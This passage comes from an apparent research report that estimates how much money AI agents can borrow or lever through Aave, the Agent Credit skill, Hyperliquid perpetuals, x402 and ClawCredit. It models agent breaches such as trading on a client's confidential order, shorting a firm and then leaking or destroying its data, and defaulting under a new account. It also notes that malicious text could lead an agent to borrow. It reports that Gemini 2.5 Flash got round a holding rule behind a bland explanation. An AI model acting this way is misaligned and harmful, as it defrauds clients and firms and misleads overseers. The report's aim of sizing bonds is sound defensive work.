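After three rounds of borrowing, a 5% rise in ETH earns the agent $1,476, compared with $500 on its own $10,000. Close to the limit, it earns about $2,500. The pool can therefore raise the agent's gain from a breach up to fivefold if the agent profits by knowing where a price is going, as with the client's confidential order. If a checker catches half of such breaches, the bond has to rise from $1,000 to as much as $5,000.

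The fivefold figure is an upper bound in practice for two reasons. Governance tends to set higher ratios for stable and heavily traded tokens, whose prices a single client's order is least likely to move by 5%. The safety margin also shrinks with each round. With a liquidation threshold of 85%, the agent in the table can withstand a price fall of 22% without being liquidated after three rounds, but only about 6% near the fivefold limit.

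Chiu and Danisman counted a loan as part of a borrowing cycle if the borrower swapped it for more collateral within a day and borrowed again within the next day. These loans made up about $22 billion of the $103 billion borrowed, but only 579 users, 2% of the total, took them. These users had a median health factor of 1.44, compared with 1.84 for other borrowers, and their median number of liquidations was twice as high.

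The most leveraged positions pair two tokens whose prices move together. LlamaRisk (2026), which advises Aave on risk, described the twenty largest deposits of the stablecoin USDe on the MegaETH blockchain. Their owners had deposited about $199 million and borrowed about $178 million of another stablecoin, USDm, so their leverage was about 9.5. A position with the median health factor, 1.04, could be liquidated if USDe fell about 4% against USDm.

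People usually borrow dollars against dollars because the collateral yields more than the borrowing rate. With leverage λ, a yield d on the collateral and a borrowing rate b, the yearly return on equity is λd − (λ − 1)b. If d is 5% and b is 4%, a position with leverage of 9.5 earns 13.5% a year. If higher utilisation pushes b to 6%, the same position loses 3.5% of equity a year.

Building such a position used to take several transactions. According to Coin Insider's *Aave Launches One-Transaction Leveraged Lending on Ethereum and Avalanche*, users of Aave Pro, the interface for V4, have been able to do it in one since 26 November 2026, with a flash loan providing the temporary funding. On Ethereum, the user needs at least $50 of equity.

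### Ceilings on one wallet

A wallet on Aave can borrow up to the smallest of three amounts: its unused borrowing power, the tokens left in the pool, and the room left under the token's borrow cap. Aave does not set a credit limit for each borrower.

A borrow cap limits how much of one token all users together can owe. According to Aave's *Supply/Borrow Caps*, a cap of zero means there is no limit, and lowering a cap below the existing debt blocks new loans but doesn't affect existing ones. In May 2026, LlamaRisk counted 11,181 GNO, the token of the Gnosis network, borrowed on Aave against a cap of 20,000. One wallet with enough collateral could have borrowed the remaining 8,819. LlamaRisk proposed lowering the cap because so much of it was unused.

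Supply caps limit how much of a token users can deposit, and therefore how much collateral they can add. In August 2026 the USDe cap on the Monad blockchain was 40 million, and existing deposits left room for only 873 more. LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026) recommended doubling the cap. The market's 90% loan-to-value ratio allows leverage of up to ten times, but a borrower with a lot of money can reach the supply cap first. According to Spark's *Supply/Borrow Caps*, supply caps also help protect against borrowers who inflate the price of their collateral to borrow more than it is worth.

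For new or volatile tokens, Aave V3 has an isolation mode. A user who borrows against an isolated token can't combine it with other collateral, and can borrow only stablecoins that Aave's governance has approved. Each isolated token also has a debt ceiling, which Aave's *Isolation Mode* defines as the maximum dollar amount that can be borrowed against it. Loans to other users count towards the ceiling, so an agent may be unable to borrow because others have already reached it.

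An agent cannot avoid any of these limits by splitting its money between wallets, because the limits apply to the token rather than the user. But each limit covers only one market, and Aave runs on many blockchains, each with its own caps.

The caps hardly matter for most agents, because an agent with $10,000 runs out of collateral long before it reaches a limit in the millions. By contrast, BTCS, a Nasdaq-listed company, owed about $54 million on Aave in November 2026, according to Coin Insider's *BTCS Reports $54 Million in Aave Debt*. Aave's contracts would have lent the same amount to an anonymous wallet with the same collateral.

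### Agent Credit and borrowing on someone else's deposit

Credit delegation lets a wallet borrow against a deposit it doesn't own, with the owner's permission, and the debt goes on the owner's account. Aave originally presented this as an arrangement between parties who had signed a legal agreement. Aave's *Credit Delegation* describes a contract signed off the blockchain, after which the owner sets a borrowing limit on the blockchain.

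Agent Credit is a free tool that lets an AI agent borrow in this way. It is a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, and it is available from ClawHub, a registry for users of the agent software OpenClaw. The developer aaronjmars, in *Agent Credit*, gives the steps:

1. The owner deposits collateral on Aave.
2. The owner approves the agent's wallet to borrow up to a chosen amount of a particular token.
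3. The agent borrows, and the tokens arrive in its own wallet.
4. The agent repays, which reduces the owner's debt.

In the developer's example, an owner with $10,000 of collateral at an LTV of 80% has $8,000 of borrowing power. The owner lets the agent borrow at most 500 USDC and 0.1 WETH (ETH in token form). If the agent borrows both amounts in full and never repays, the owner owes 500 USDC and 0.1 WETH plus interest. The WETH debt grows in dollar terms if ETH rises. The agent loses only transaction fees. Aave's lenders are as safe as before, because the owner's collateral still covers the debt.

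If the owner approves an unlimited amount, the agent could draw the whole $8,000. With a liquidation threshold of 85%, the position would be liquidated if the collateral lost about 6% of its value, and the owner would lose the liquidator's bonus as well as the stolen money. The developer warns against unlimited approvals, and a security review on ClawHub suggests starting with $50 to $100.

Aave's contracts enforce the approved amount and the owner's borrowing power, but the tool's other limits are weaker. By default, its scripts refuse a loan of more than 1,000 USDC, or one that would bring the owner's health factor below 1.5. These limits are stored in a settings file on the agent's computer, along with the private key to the agent's wallet. Anyone with the key can bypass the scripts and send requests directly to Aave. The 1,000 USDC cap also applies to each transaction separately, so ten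 loans could total 10,000 USDC. A later review in ClawHub's *Agent Credit* found that the tool does not fully enforce its safety limits and that an agent could borrow at more risk of liquidation than the owner expected. An estimate of the largest gain should therefore ignore the scripts' limits and count the full approved amount, up to the owner's borrowing power.

There is little sign that anyone uses the tool. In April 2026 its ClawHub listing showed 1,400 downloads, one star, and what appear to be zero current and all-time installs. A second listing, *agent-credit* by aaronjmars on the registry SkillsCat, shows two unlabelled numbers, 22 and 4. Neither listing mentions any loans, and a download doesn't show that an owner approved an amount. Loans on Aave are public, so a researcher could count the delegated ones, though it would be harder to tell which borrowers were AI agents.

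How much delegation adds to the largest gain depends on who controls the agent. An operator who delegates to their own agent gains nothing if the agent keeps the borrowed money, because the operator owes the debt. If the agent pursues its own profit, or a thief has its key, the gain is everything the agent can borrow. The security review describes another route, in which the agent reads malicious text that causes it to borrow.

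A bond that the agent funds with delegated credit is as weak as one funded with any other loan it can walk away from, but the owner of the collateral bears the loss instead of the lender. A loan against the agent's own ETH does not weaken the bond in this way, because the agent must repay the loan or lose the ETH.

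## Language models trading perpetual futures on Hyperliquid

An agent can get leverage from a perpetual future with a single order, without borrowing repeatedly as it would from a lending pool. It posts margin with an exchange and chooses how large a position to hold against that margin.

The exchange BitMEX launched the first live perpetual future in 2016, and the contract now dominates crypto derivatives. Chitra (2026), in *Autodeleveraging*, puts the 2024 volume on centralised exchanges such as Binance at nearly $58.5 trillion, more than three times those exchanges' trading in the coins themselves. Early decentralised exchanges, which did not identify their customers, could offer little more than five times leverage. Hyperliquid is a hybrid in which anyone can deposit and withdraw pseudonymously without permission, while a small group controls the price sources, the markets and the handling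 of insolvent accounts.

### Margin, funding and liquidation

Suppose an agent has $10,000 and expects a token's price to rise. It uses 20 times leverage to open a long position, which gains when the price goes up. The position's notional, or full market value, is $200,000. A 3% rise earns the agent $6,000, or 60% of its money.

The exchange sets two minimums, both as a share of notional. The initial margin is what a trader needs to open the position, and at 20 times leverage it is 5%. The maintenance margin is what the trader must keep afterwards. Sepper (2026), in *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)*, defines equity as the collateral plus or minus the gain or loss so far. Once equity drops below the maintenance margin, the exchange liquidates the position. If that margin is 2.5%, liquidation begins after a fall of x, where

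10,000 − 200,000x = 0.025 × 200,000 × (1 − x).

With a maintenance margin of 2.5%, an agent that puts up $10,000 for a long position at twenty times leverage is liquidated when the price falls about 2.6%. By then it has lost $5,128, and the remaining $4,872 protects the exchange against further losses while it closes the position. A fall of 5% would leave nothing. In general, a position with leverage λ and maintenance margin m is liquidated after a fall of x = (1/λ − m)/(1 − m). With the same maintenance margin, that is 7.7% at ten times leverage and 17.9% at five times.

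A perpetual never expires, so funding payments, rather than a settlement date, keep its price close to the token's. When the perpetual trades above the token, traders with long positions pay those with short positions, which gain when the price falls. When it trades below, the shorts pay the longs. Funding is based on the notional, the full value of the position, so high leverage makes it expensive relative to the margin, especially over days or weeks.

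### When liquidation comes too late

If the price drops 8% before the exchange can sell, the position loses $16,000. The agent posted only $10,000, so the exchange is $6,000 short of what it owes the traders on the other side. An insurance fund, which the exchange fills from trading and liquidation fees, covers such shortfalls first. If the fund runs out, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which means it forcibly closes profitable positions and their owners give up part of their gains. Hyperliquid, like most exchanges, ranks these positions by profit multiplied by leverage, a formula that BitMEX introduced, and closes the highest-ranked first.

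On 10 October 2025, Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions in this way within 12 minutes. It is unclear how much more it took from the winners than it needed. Sepper, drawing on earlier work by Chitra and colleagues, puts the shortfall at $304.5 million and the cuts at $704.6 million, an excess of about $400 million. Chitra later estimated that winners lost $45.0 million to $51.7 million more profit than necessary. Part of the gap may arise because the higher figure counts whole positions rather than profits, since Chitra values the positions behind the lower estimate at roughly $653.6 million.

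Chitra also describes a moral hazard in which traders take more risk if they expect the winners to cover their losses. An anonymous agent, which can lose only its margin, has the same incentive.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known test of whether language models make money with this much leverage is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1. From 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models traded on Hyperliquid with $10,000 of real money each and no human intervention.

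Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a contest in which language models could trade perpetuals on six cryptocurrencies and were told to maximise profit. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news and no record of its earlier decisions. It could go long, go short, hold or close. When it opened a position, it had to choose the size, the leverage, and the prices at which it would take a profit or cut a loss. Leverage was limited to 20 times, according to Sina's Chinese-language review of the contests, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Nof1 allowed leverage partly because people normally use it on the exchange, and partly to test how the models managed risk.

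Nof1 published one trade in detail. On 19 October, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought perpetuals on 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20 times leverage, a notional value of about $67,000 on margin of about $3,350. Hyperliquid would have liquidated the position at $103,972, 3.8% below the purchase price, which implies a maintenance margin of about 1.3%. Funding at the time was about 56 cents per payment. The model reviewed the position 443 times and held it each time. After nearly 16 hours the price reached the model's target of $111,000. The 2.75% rise earned about $1,840 before fees, or 55% of the margin. The account was worth about $10,260 and also held a smaller position in another coin, so its total exposure was nearly eight times its value rather than 20 times.

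Most of the models did much worse than that trade suggests. The table compares the final balances implied by Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* with those in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Protos | ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
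| Grok 4 (xAI) | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $3,733 | $4,126 |

ForkLog attributes its figures to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, while Sina's figures match those of Protos. By either set, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their $60,000.

According to Protos, the two winners, Qwen and DeepSeek, had about doubled their money by 27 October, a week before the contest ended. They then lost most of the gain. Qwen made 43 trades and paid $1,654 in fees, about $38 a trade. Gemini made 238 trades and paid less than $6 a trade, so Qwen's positions must have been much larger. Each of the six models made money on only 25% to 30% of its trades. A model that takes the biggest positions is likely to finish near the top or the bottom, and one 17-day contest can't show whether Qwen's result came from skill or luck. Nof1 had warned beforehand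 that early successes might be luck.

A second round, Season 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded perpetuals on US technology stocks and the Nasdaq index, using Hyperliquid markets run by the developer Trade[XYZ]. Each model started each of four contests with $10,000, so Nof1 put up $320,000 in total. One contest imposed strict loss limits, another let the models see how their rivals were doing, and a third encouraged high leverage. A student project, *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, gives the maximum leverage in the high-leverage contest as 20 times for the index and 10 times for other assets.

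The models lost about a third of the money and finished in profit in only 6 of the 32 results, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The best was a newer Grok model, Grok 4.20, which gained 34.59% in the contest where it could see its rivals and 12.11% across all four contests, according to Sina. It made 158 trades in that one contest. Qwen, which had made 43 trades in the first season, made 1,418 under the same prompt as Grok. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 other contests, and the median model made money in only two of them. By late November 2026, Nof1 had not started Season 2, in which it plans to test its own models.

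### Two fleets of trading agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, September 2026) provides a larger record, drawn from two systems. The researchers work at DX Research Group, which built both. In the first system, 3,505 users each gave an agent real ETH to trade a dozen memecoins (tokens that people buy mostly for fun or speculation) for 21 days in February and March 2026. These agents swapped tokens without leverage. The median account ended with about 49% of its starting value, and 16.2% of accounts finished with a profit.

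The second fleet traded perpetuals on Hyperliquid from June to August 2026. Its users created between 500 and 599 agents, with roughly 100 active at a time. Most traded simulated $10,000 accounts at live prices, and a few used real money.

Median leverage in this fleet was five times, and the agents hardly adjusted it for risk. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had swung over the previous 24 hours. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest, but median leverage was 5.0 in every group. As a result, 4.3% of positions in the most volatile group were liquidated, compared with 0.7% in the calmest.

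Of the 6,400 positions, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the gross loss (the total before subtracting gains). The simulation was lenient. It charged no funding, filled every order at the current price, and liquidated positions later than Hyperliquid would. With real accounts, the liquidations would have cost more.

The leverage came largely from the users' settings. Each step up on a five-level risk setting raised leverage by 0.425 on average. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed price trends at the highest trading frequency, which held roughly 11% of the positions.

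Fees explain only part of the losses. From 8 June to 26 July the fleet lost $217,000, and it would have lost $148,000 without fees. In August its agents closed 41% of their trades at a profit, compared with 50% for a group of ordinary Hyperliquid traders. Ordinary traders are a weak benchmark, since researchers at Stanford and Columbia estimated that retail users lost about $1.1 billion on Hyperliquid between March 2025 and June 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *Perpetual Futures Head to US Shores* (2026).

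Better models may not fix this soon. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations to three models available in June 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and detected no difference in the quality of the models' decisions. A replay is weaker evidence than live trading, and these agents had no private information.

### Leverage without skill

Let r be the price change a trader bets on, and f the cost of opening and closing the position, as a fraction of notional. Until liquidation, the return on margin at leverage λ is λ(r − f). If the trader can't predict r, its average is zero, so the average return is −λf. The spread of outcomes grows in proportion to λ. Barton and colleagues compared periods using a fee of 0.055% for each side of a trade. At that fee, opening and closing a position costs 0.55% of margin at five times leverage and 2.2% at 20 times. An agent that made 50 such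 trades at 20 times leverage would pay more in fees than its starting margin.

These losses should give little reassurance to someone setting a bond. The agents lost because they could not tell where prices were going, which an agent trading on a client's confidential order, as in the earlier example, would know. Agents could also take more leverage than they usually choose, so an estimate of the largest gain should start from the exchange's maximum leverage, applied to all the agent's money, unless something outside the agent enforces a lower limit.

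Instructions alone did not make the agents trade more safely. The researchers who ran the two fleets tried requiring the model to calculate how far the price was from liquidation before it opened a position. Agents did so in 45% of cases and then chose the same sizes as before. Their positions were liquidated more often than the others (5.8% against 1.2%), probably because the agents that did the calculation were already the aggressive ones. An automatic exit rule in the software that places the orders would have helped. When the researchers recalculated the trades with exits at a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the average result improved by 0.39% of the position, though the fleet still lost money.

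In a Nof1 trial before the contest, a rule let the test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, hold a position at most three times in a row. Its private reasoning included complaints about the rule. The model then changed its trading plan, giving a bland explanation, and went back to holding.

### Shorting a token and then harming the firm

An agent that works inside a firm might be able to make the price of the firm's token fall and profit from it. It could sell the token short and then break its agreement in a way that damages the firm, for example by disclosing confidential data. With $10,000 at 20 times leverage, it could gain up to $60,000 from a 30% fall.

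Short positions can make some breaches profitable that otherwise would not be. Destroying a firm's records earns an agent nothing by itself, so a bond based on what the agent could steal would not account for this risk. But an agent with a short position on the firm has a reason to destroy its records. The firm need not have issued a token, because perpetuals on Hyperliquid also track the shares of listed companies.

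The harm can exceed the gain by much more than it did in the bZx attacks. If the firm's tokens are worth $100 million in total, a 30% fall costs their holders $30 million, while the agent gains $60,000.

With a maintenance margin of 2.5%, the exchange liquidates a short position at 20 times leverage after the price rises only 2.4%. Ordinary short sellers have to keep their positions open through such rises while they wait for bad news. An agent that decides when the bad news arrives can hold its position for much less time, so it can use more leverage.

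Trading itself can also move prices. Hyperliquid introduced emergency safeguards after two incidents in thinly traded tokens, which Chitra lists as the XPL price spike and the JellyJelly attack. Agents running on the same model can push a price together without planning to. In the memecoin fleet, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour.

### What limits the gain

Open interest is the total notional value of the contracts outstanding, and every contract has a long side and a short side. If an exchange caps a token's open interest at $1 million, nobody can be short more than $1 million of it there, so an agent can earn at most $300,000 from a 30% fall in its price. Like Aave's caps, this one applies to all accounts combined.

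An agent that shorts also depends on the traders on the long side being able to pay. If they all hold their positions at ten times leverage, they have posted 10% of the notional, and a sudden 30% price drop leaves them owing three times their margin. On a $200,000 short, the agent's paper profit is $60,000, of which $40,000 has to come from the insurance fund. If the fund is empty, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, and an agent with a large profit and high leverage is among the first whose position it closes. A slower fall is better for the agent because the exchange can sell the failing positions to new buyers before their margin is gone.

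Order-book depth is the amount that other traders are offering to buy or sell near the market price. A large order uses up the best offers and then fills at worse prices. The average loss compared with the starting price is called slippage. In Sepper's example, selling 100 bitcoin at a market price of $60,000 loses $180,000, or 3%, to slippage.

Sepper's simplest model assumes that the price moves in proportion to the size of the order, so the average price is worse by half the total move. Take a token at $10, and suppose that selling 100,000 tokens pushes the price down by $1 and that the harm to the firm will cut it by $3. An agent that shorts Q tokens and later buys them back loses half of the push on the way in and half on the way out. Its profit before fees is

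Q × (3 − 0.00001Q).

The profit peaks at $225,000 with a short of 150,000 tokens. The next table shows the largest profit that agents of different wealth could make at five times leverage.

| Agent's own money | Largest short it could open | Most profitable short | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $14,750 |
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $125,000 |
| $300,000 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $225,000 |
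| $1 million | $5 million | $1.5 million | $225,000 |

An agent's margin limits the size of its position until it reaches the limit set by the market. An open-interest cap of $1 million would reduce the last two figures to $200,000.

Depth is a less strict limit than the cap, because an agent can sell in small lots while other traders refill the order book, and so lose less to slippage. It then holds the short for longer, however, and may have to pay funding. Depth can also disappear when the agent needs it. Sepper compares two order books of $1 million each, one supplied by 100 market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) and the other by two. If one firm leaves each book, the first loses 1% of its depth and the second loses half. In the example above, if depth had halved by the time the agent bought back its tokens, the highest possible profit would be $150,000.

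Exchanges also limit position size and leverage on each token. Sepper notes that they typically set these limits when they list the token and seldom revise them, so a limit may be too generous for a market that has since become thin. An exchange's limits apply only on that exchange, so an agent could hold shorts on several, or borrow the token from a lending pool up to the pool's cap and sell it. An estimate of the largest gain has to add up all these positions.

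### Who may trade, and how regulators treat the exchange

Hyperliquid does not serve customers in the United States, according to UA.News' *CFTC chair* (November 2026), but this restriction by country doesn't identify its other customers. In September, Terry Duffy, who runs the US exchange group CME, complained that Hyperliquid has "no KYC, so we don't even know who's on the platform", according to Asianet Newsable's *HYPE Climbs As Hyperliquid Gets A Regulated Gateway*. CME is a competitor, but Chitra also describes decentralised exchanges as places anyone can trade without revealing their identity.

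Trades on Hyperliquid are public, and Nof1 chose the exchange partly so that outsiders could verify its results. An investigator could therefore find a large short opened shortly before a firm came to harm. But the record would show an account address, and linking that address to an agent or its operator would take other evidence. Needing this evidence lowers the chance that a checker could prove the breach, which raises the bond required.

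The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has not exempted such exchanges from its rules. On 19 November 2026 its chairman, Michael Selig, described two ways for them to serve US retail traders: register as an exchange, or work with one that is already registered. He ruled out special exemptions for trading on a blockchain (Stephanie, 2026, *CFTC chair outlines two paths for Hyperliquid’s US entry*). Registered exchanges must watch for manipulation and keep records (Coin Insider, *CFTC Chair Outlines Possible Hyperliquid US Entry Routes*). Selig did not approve Hyperliquid in these remarks.

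Some companies are trying the second route. In September, Payward, the parent of the crypto exchange Kraken, announced that it wants to use Hyperliquid's technology to offer perpetuals to US customers through Bitnomial, its CFTC-regulated exchange. A planned feature, which in September was still running only on a test network, would let operators like Payward restrict their markets to approved users. The feature is optional, and Hyperliquid said its existing markets would not change. In October, Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to run regulated markets with Trade[XYZ] and plans to identify customers. Both projects still need approval.

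ICE had taken a different position in May, when it and CME called for an investigation into possible market manipulation and sanctions violations on Hyperliquid. By November, neither the CFTC nor the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, had publicly announced enforcement action against Hyperliquid. That month, Hong Kong's securities regulator put the exchange on its list of suspicious trading platforms, saying it had no licence and was suspected of serving or courting Hong Kong investors.

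US customers may soon be able to trade perpetuals without Hyperliquid. The CFTC approved bitcoin perpetuals in May 2026 and stock perpetuals in November, and the broker Robinhood plans to offer bitcoin and ether contracts with up to 10x leverage, according to BigGo Finance. CME and a group backed by the trading firm Citadel Securities are suing the CFTC, arguing that the contracts are swaps and that the SEC should oversee them.

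## Paying through x402 and buying on credit through ClawCredit

Agents need money for ordinary purchases such as data, web searches and computing time, as well as for trading. x402 is an open standard that lets software pay for web requests, usually in stablecoins. Coinbase introduced it in May 2025 and built it on HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". An x402 purchase normally involves no credit, because the buyer pays before receiving anything. ClawCredit, a service from the company t54, adds credit by paying the seller for the agent and collecting the money later.

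### Who waits for money during a payment

*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an x402 payment into ten steps, which the table condenses to seven. The facilitator is a company that checks payments for sellers and submits them to the blockchain.

| Step | What happens | Who could lose money at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent asks a server for something, such as a weather report | Nobody |
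| Price | The server replies with status 402, the amount and the address to pay | Nobody |
| Signed payment | The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request | Nobody |
| Check | The seller sends the authorisation to the facilitator, which validates it | Nobody |
| Work | The seller produces the result but keeps it back | The seller, if the payment then fails |
| Settlement | The facilitator submits the payment and the blockchain transfers the money | The buyer, who has paid and has nothing yet |
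| Delivery | The seller sends the result | The buyer, if the result is missing or worthless |

The seller gives credit only between doing the work and settling the payment, usually for the cost of one request and for a few seconds. The payment can still fail in that time because a signed authorisation does not reserve any money. An agent with $1 in its wallet could sign $1 authorisations for ten sellers at almost the same moment, and only one payment would go through. The other nine sellers would have worked for nothing, but the agent would gain little, since it would receive only the one result it paid for.

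An agent gains more when a seller's software delivers a service without first collecting payment. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort 377 problem reports from 75 software projects for agents and blockchains, and nine of the reports concerned payment settlement. In one project, the server kept the finished work available after payment failed. In another, it checked the payment authorisation and ran the service but never collected the money. A buyer who finds such a fault can use the service for free until somebody fixes it, usually by blocking delivery until settlement succeeds.

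Between settlement and delivery, the buyer is in effect lending to the seller. The blockchain cannot reverse the payment, so a dissatisfied buyer depends on the seller to send a separate refund. If an agent is the seller, its largest gain includes whatever buyers will pay before they learn that it doesn't deliver. That is little money at a few cents per request, but it would be a serious problem for sales of hotel rooms or freelance work.

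For such purchases, *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) proposes an escrow that releases the money only once there is evidence of delivery. This still involves some credit, because if a customer cancels after the release and the seller has already spent the money, the company running the system may have to fund the refund. The proposal limits this exposure by holding back part of each seller's income, delaying payouts and capping the refundable total. It is a design, and a working version has not yet been measured.

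### Vouchers and batches

The fixed-price payment in the table is the "exact" scheme, one of three that x402 specifies. Under "upto", the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. Under "batch-settlement", the seller serves many requests and collects payment for them together. The buyer has to put money into escrow first, so this isn't credit, although x402 describes each signed promise as a cumulative "I owe you".

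x402's *Batch Settlement* explains the mechanism. Suppose a request costs at most $0.01. By default the agent deposits five times that price, so $0.05. With its first request it signs a voucher for $0.01, with its second a voucher for $0.02, and so on. Each voucher covers the running total, so the seller needs only the latest one. The seller checks the signature, serves the request without waiting for the blockchain, and later claims the money from escrow. When the deposit runs out, the agent has to top it up.

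The seller still risks the agent withdrawing the deposit before the seller claims what it is owed, so the escrow contract delays withdrawals. In x402's sample code the delay is one day and the seller claims every minute, so the agent could withdraw money it owes only if the seller's system stopped claiming for a day or lost its stored vouchers. Even then, the seller could not lose more than the deposit. Because this credit is secured by the deposit, it doesn't let an agent buy anything it couldn't already afford.

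According to Mohammadkhani and colleagues, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has proposed a fourth scheme that separates the signed promise from the payment altogether. If the buyer locked up no money in the meantime, the seller would be giving credit. In *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) suggest examining any such scheme by the evidence the seller requires before providing the service. A seller gives credit only if it accepts a signature instead of waiting for the blockchain to record the payment, and only up to the amount that no deposit covers.

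### How much money moves

Headline counts of x402 payments run to hundreds of millions, but far less money moves than those counts suggest. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, whose data now extend to 1 September 2026, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 432,913 settlements worth $130,171 in total through one x402 contract on Base, a low-fee blockchain launched by Coinbase. The median payment was $0.0012, and about 95% were below one cent.

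About 80% of that money moved on a single day, 4 December 2025. Most of the day's transfers came from a chain of wallets passing the same money along. One wallet received $9,997 and split it between others, which split it again, so each round added almost $9,997 to the day's total. At least $43,586 was money counted more than once, which is 42% of the day's value and a third of the value in the whole record. The busiest month, March 2026, had 240,098 settlements worth only $326 altogether. By August the contract handled only 1,098.

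These figures leave out payments that facilitators settle without this contract. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.12 million across 30 facilitators on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

Ling and colleagues then traced where the money went to try to determine how many of these payments were genuine. The usual signs of fake trading are little help because real agents also pay at regular intervals, in identical tiny amounts, from wallets that one company may have funded. If a treasury funds a group of wallets, the wallets pay a "seller", and the seller returns the money to the treasury, nobody outside the group has sold anything. The researchers sorted the settlements as follows.

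| Category | Share of settlements | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a closed group |
| Internal | 63.78% | Payer and seller belonged to one linked group of wallets |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | The money reached somebody outside any group they could identify |

The fictitious payments made up 54.08% of the value. Independent business could be anywhere between $187,861, the sum that demonstrably reached a service in the main public catalogue, and about $20.3 million, the value left after excluding the fictitious payments. The upper limit is generous because it includes the internal payments. Some of these may be legitimate bookkeeping by a company that holds wallets for its customers, but such bookkeeping isn't evidence that strangers are trading.

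Jin and colleagues give a later count that does not separate out self-dealing. In the 30 days before 3 August 2026, 16,892 buyers on Base made 11.64 million payments worth $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents each. That is about $21,000 a day, compared with $158,000 a day in the longer record. The studies used different lists of facilitator addresses, which may explain part of the difference.

Estimates of the total value of x402 payments depend heavily on the counting method, because the blockchain does not label these payments. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that they look the same as any other authorised transfer of USDC. Counting every such transfer on Base would have given Ling and colleagues only 3% more payments, but would have raised the total value from $44 million to $772 million.

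Spending per buyer is more useful than total spending for estimating the largest gain. In Jin and colleagues' data, it averages about $38 a month, so a seller that gave an average buyer a month's credit and was never repaid would lose about $38. A few heavy users spend far more, and most spend less. There is also not much to buy. In June 2026 the catalogue listed 25,163 resources on Base, but they belonged to only 811 payment addresses, and 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more.

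### ClawCredit

ClawCredit is for agents that have no cryptocurrency but want to use x402 services. Its instructions for agents, in ClawHub's *Claw Credit by t54*, describe the process:

1. The agent registers with an invitation code. It submits the code of its main decision-making function, its instructions, and a record of a recent session.
2. t54 sets a credit limit in dollars.
3. When the agent wants to buy something, it sends t54 the seller's address, the price and the request.
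4. t54 decides whether to approve that purchase. If it does, it pays the seller in stablecoins and passes the result back to the agent.
5. A person repays later by connecting a wallet to a web page and clicking a button. The instructions tell agents not to repay by themselves for now.

t54 updates an agent's credit limit "daily or dynamically", according to its *ClawCredit SDK for Open Claw*, based on the agent's credit history, how fully it has integrated the software, and how much risk information it supplies. To get reliable approvals, the agent also has to send a trace of its reasoning. The process collects a lot of data about the user, and a copy of the instructions that Rizaldiii uploaded to ClawHub (*T54*) tells the agent to get the user's consent first.

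All of this is the company's own description, and nothing in it shows that the method predicts repayment. An agent's code may show that it can do useful work, but a capable agent can still refuse to repay. A borrower can also submit the same code for several agents, or change the code after approval. The reasoning trace has a similar weakness, because the borrower controls the software that produces it. t54's software also removes encrypted reasoning and the details of tool results before sending the session record, mainly to save space. The instructions warn that fabricated or minimal material leads to low credit limits or rejection, but don't explain how t54 detects fabrication.

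Neither document gives a typical or maximum credit limit, a default rate, the total of loans outstanding, or the consequence for a borrower who doesn't repay. The sample purchases cost $1.50 and $5, which suggests small credit lines, though the limits could be higher. Since t54 pays the seller at once and the payment is final, the seller loses nothing if the borrower defaults, and the loss presumably falls on t54 or whoever funds it.

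The service also appears to have few users. At one point its ClawHub listing showed 1,600 downloads and what appears to be one installation, though these figures would not include agents that installed t54's software another way. ClawHub's automated security check had flagged the package as suspicious.

An agent that owns nothing can buy computing time or data with a ClawCredit line, but not with a flash loan. This credit increases the most the agent could gain if a breach requires paid tools.

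Turning the credit line into cash is harder, because the money goes to the seller rather than the agent. But anyone can become an x402 seller, and a borrower who secretly controls one could buy from it and keep the payment. Circular payments like these made up more than half of the value that Ling and colleagues traced. t54 reviews every purchase and may catch such payments, but it has published no results. An estimate of the largest gain should therefore count the whole credit line as cash.

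### Default under a new name

Registration involves giving details of the agent, and the steps don't mention a passport or company number. The invitation may be traceable to a person, but if it isn't, it's unclear what stops a borrower from defaulting and opening another account.

Let c be the credit limit and k the cost of opening an account and earning that limit. A borrower who spends the whole line and disappears gains c − k, so default pays when

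c > k.

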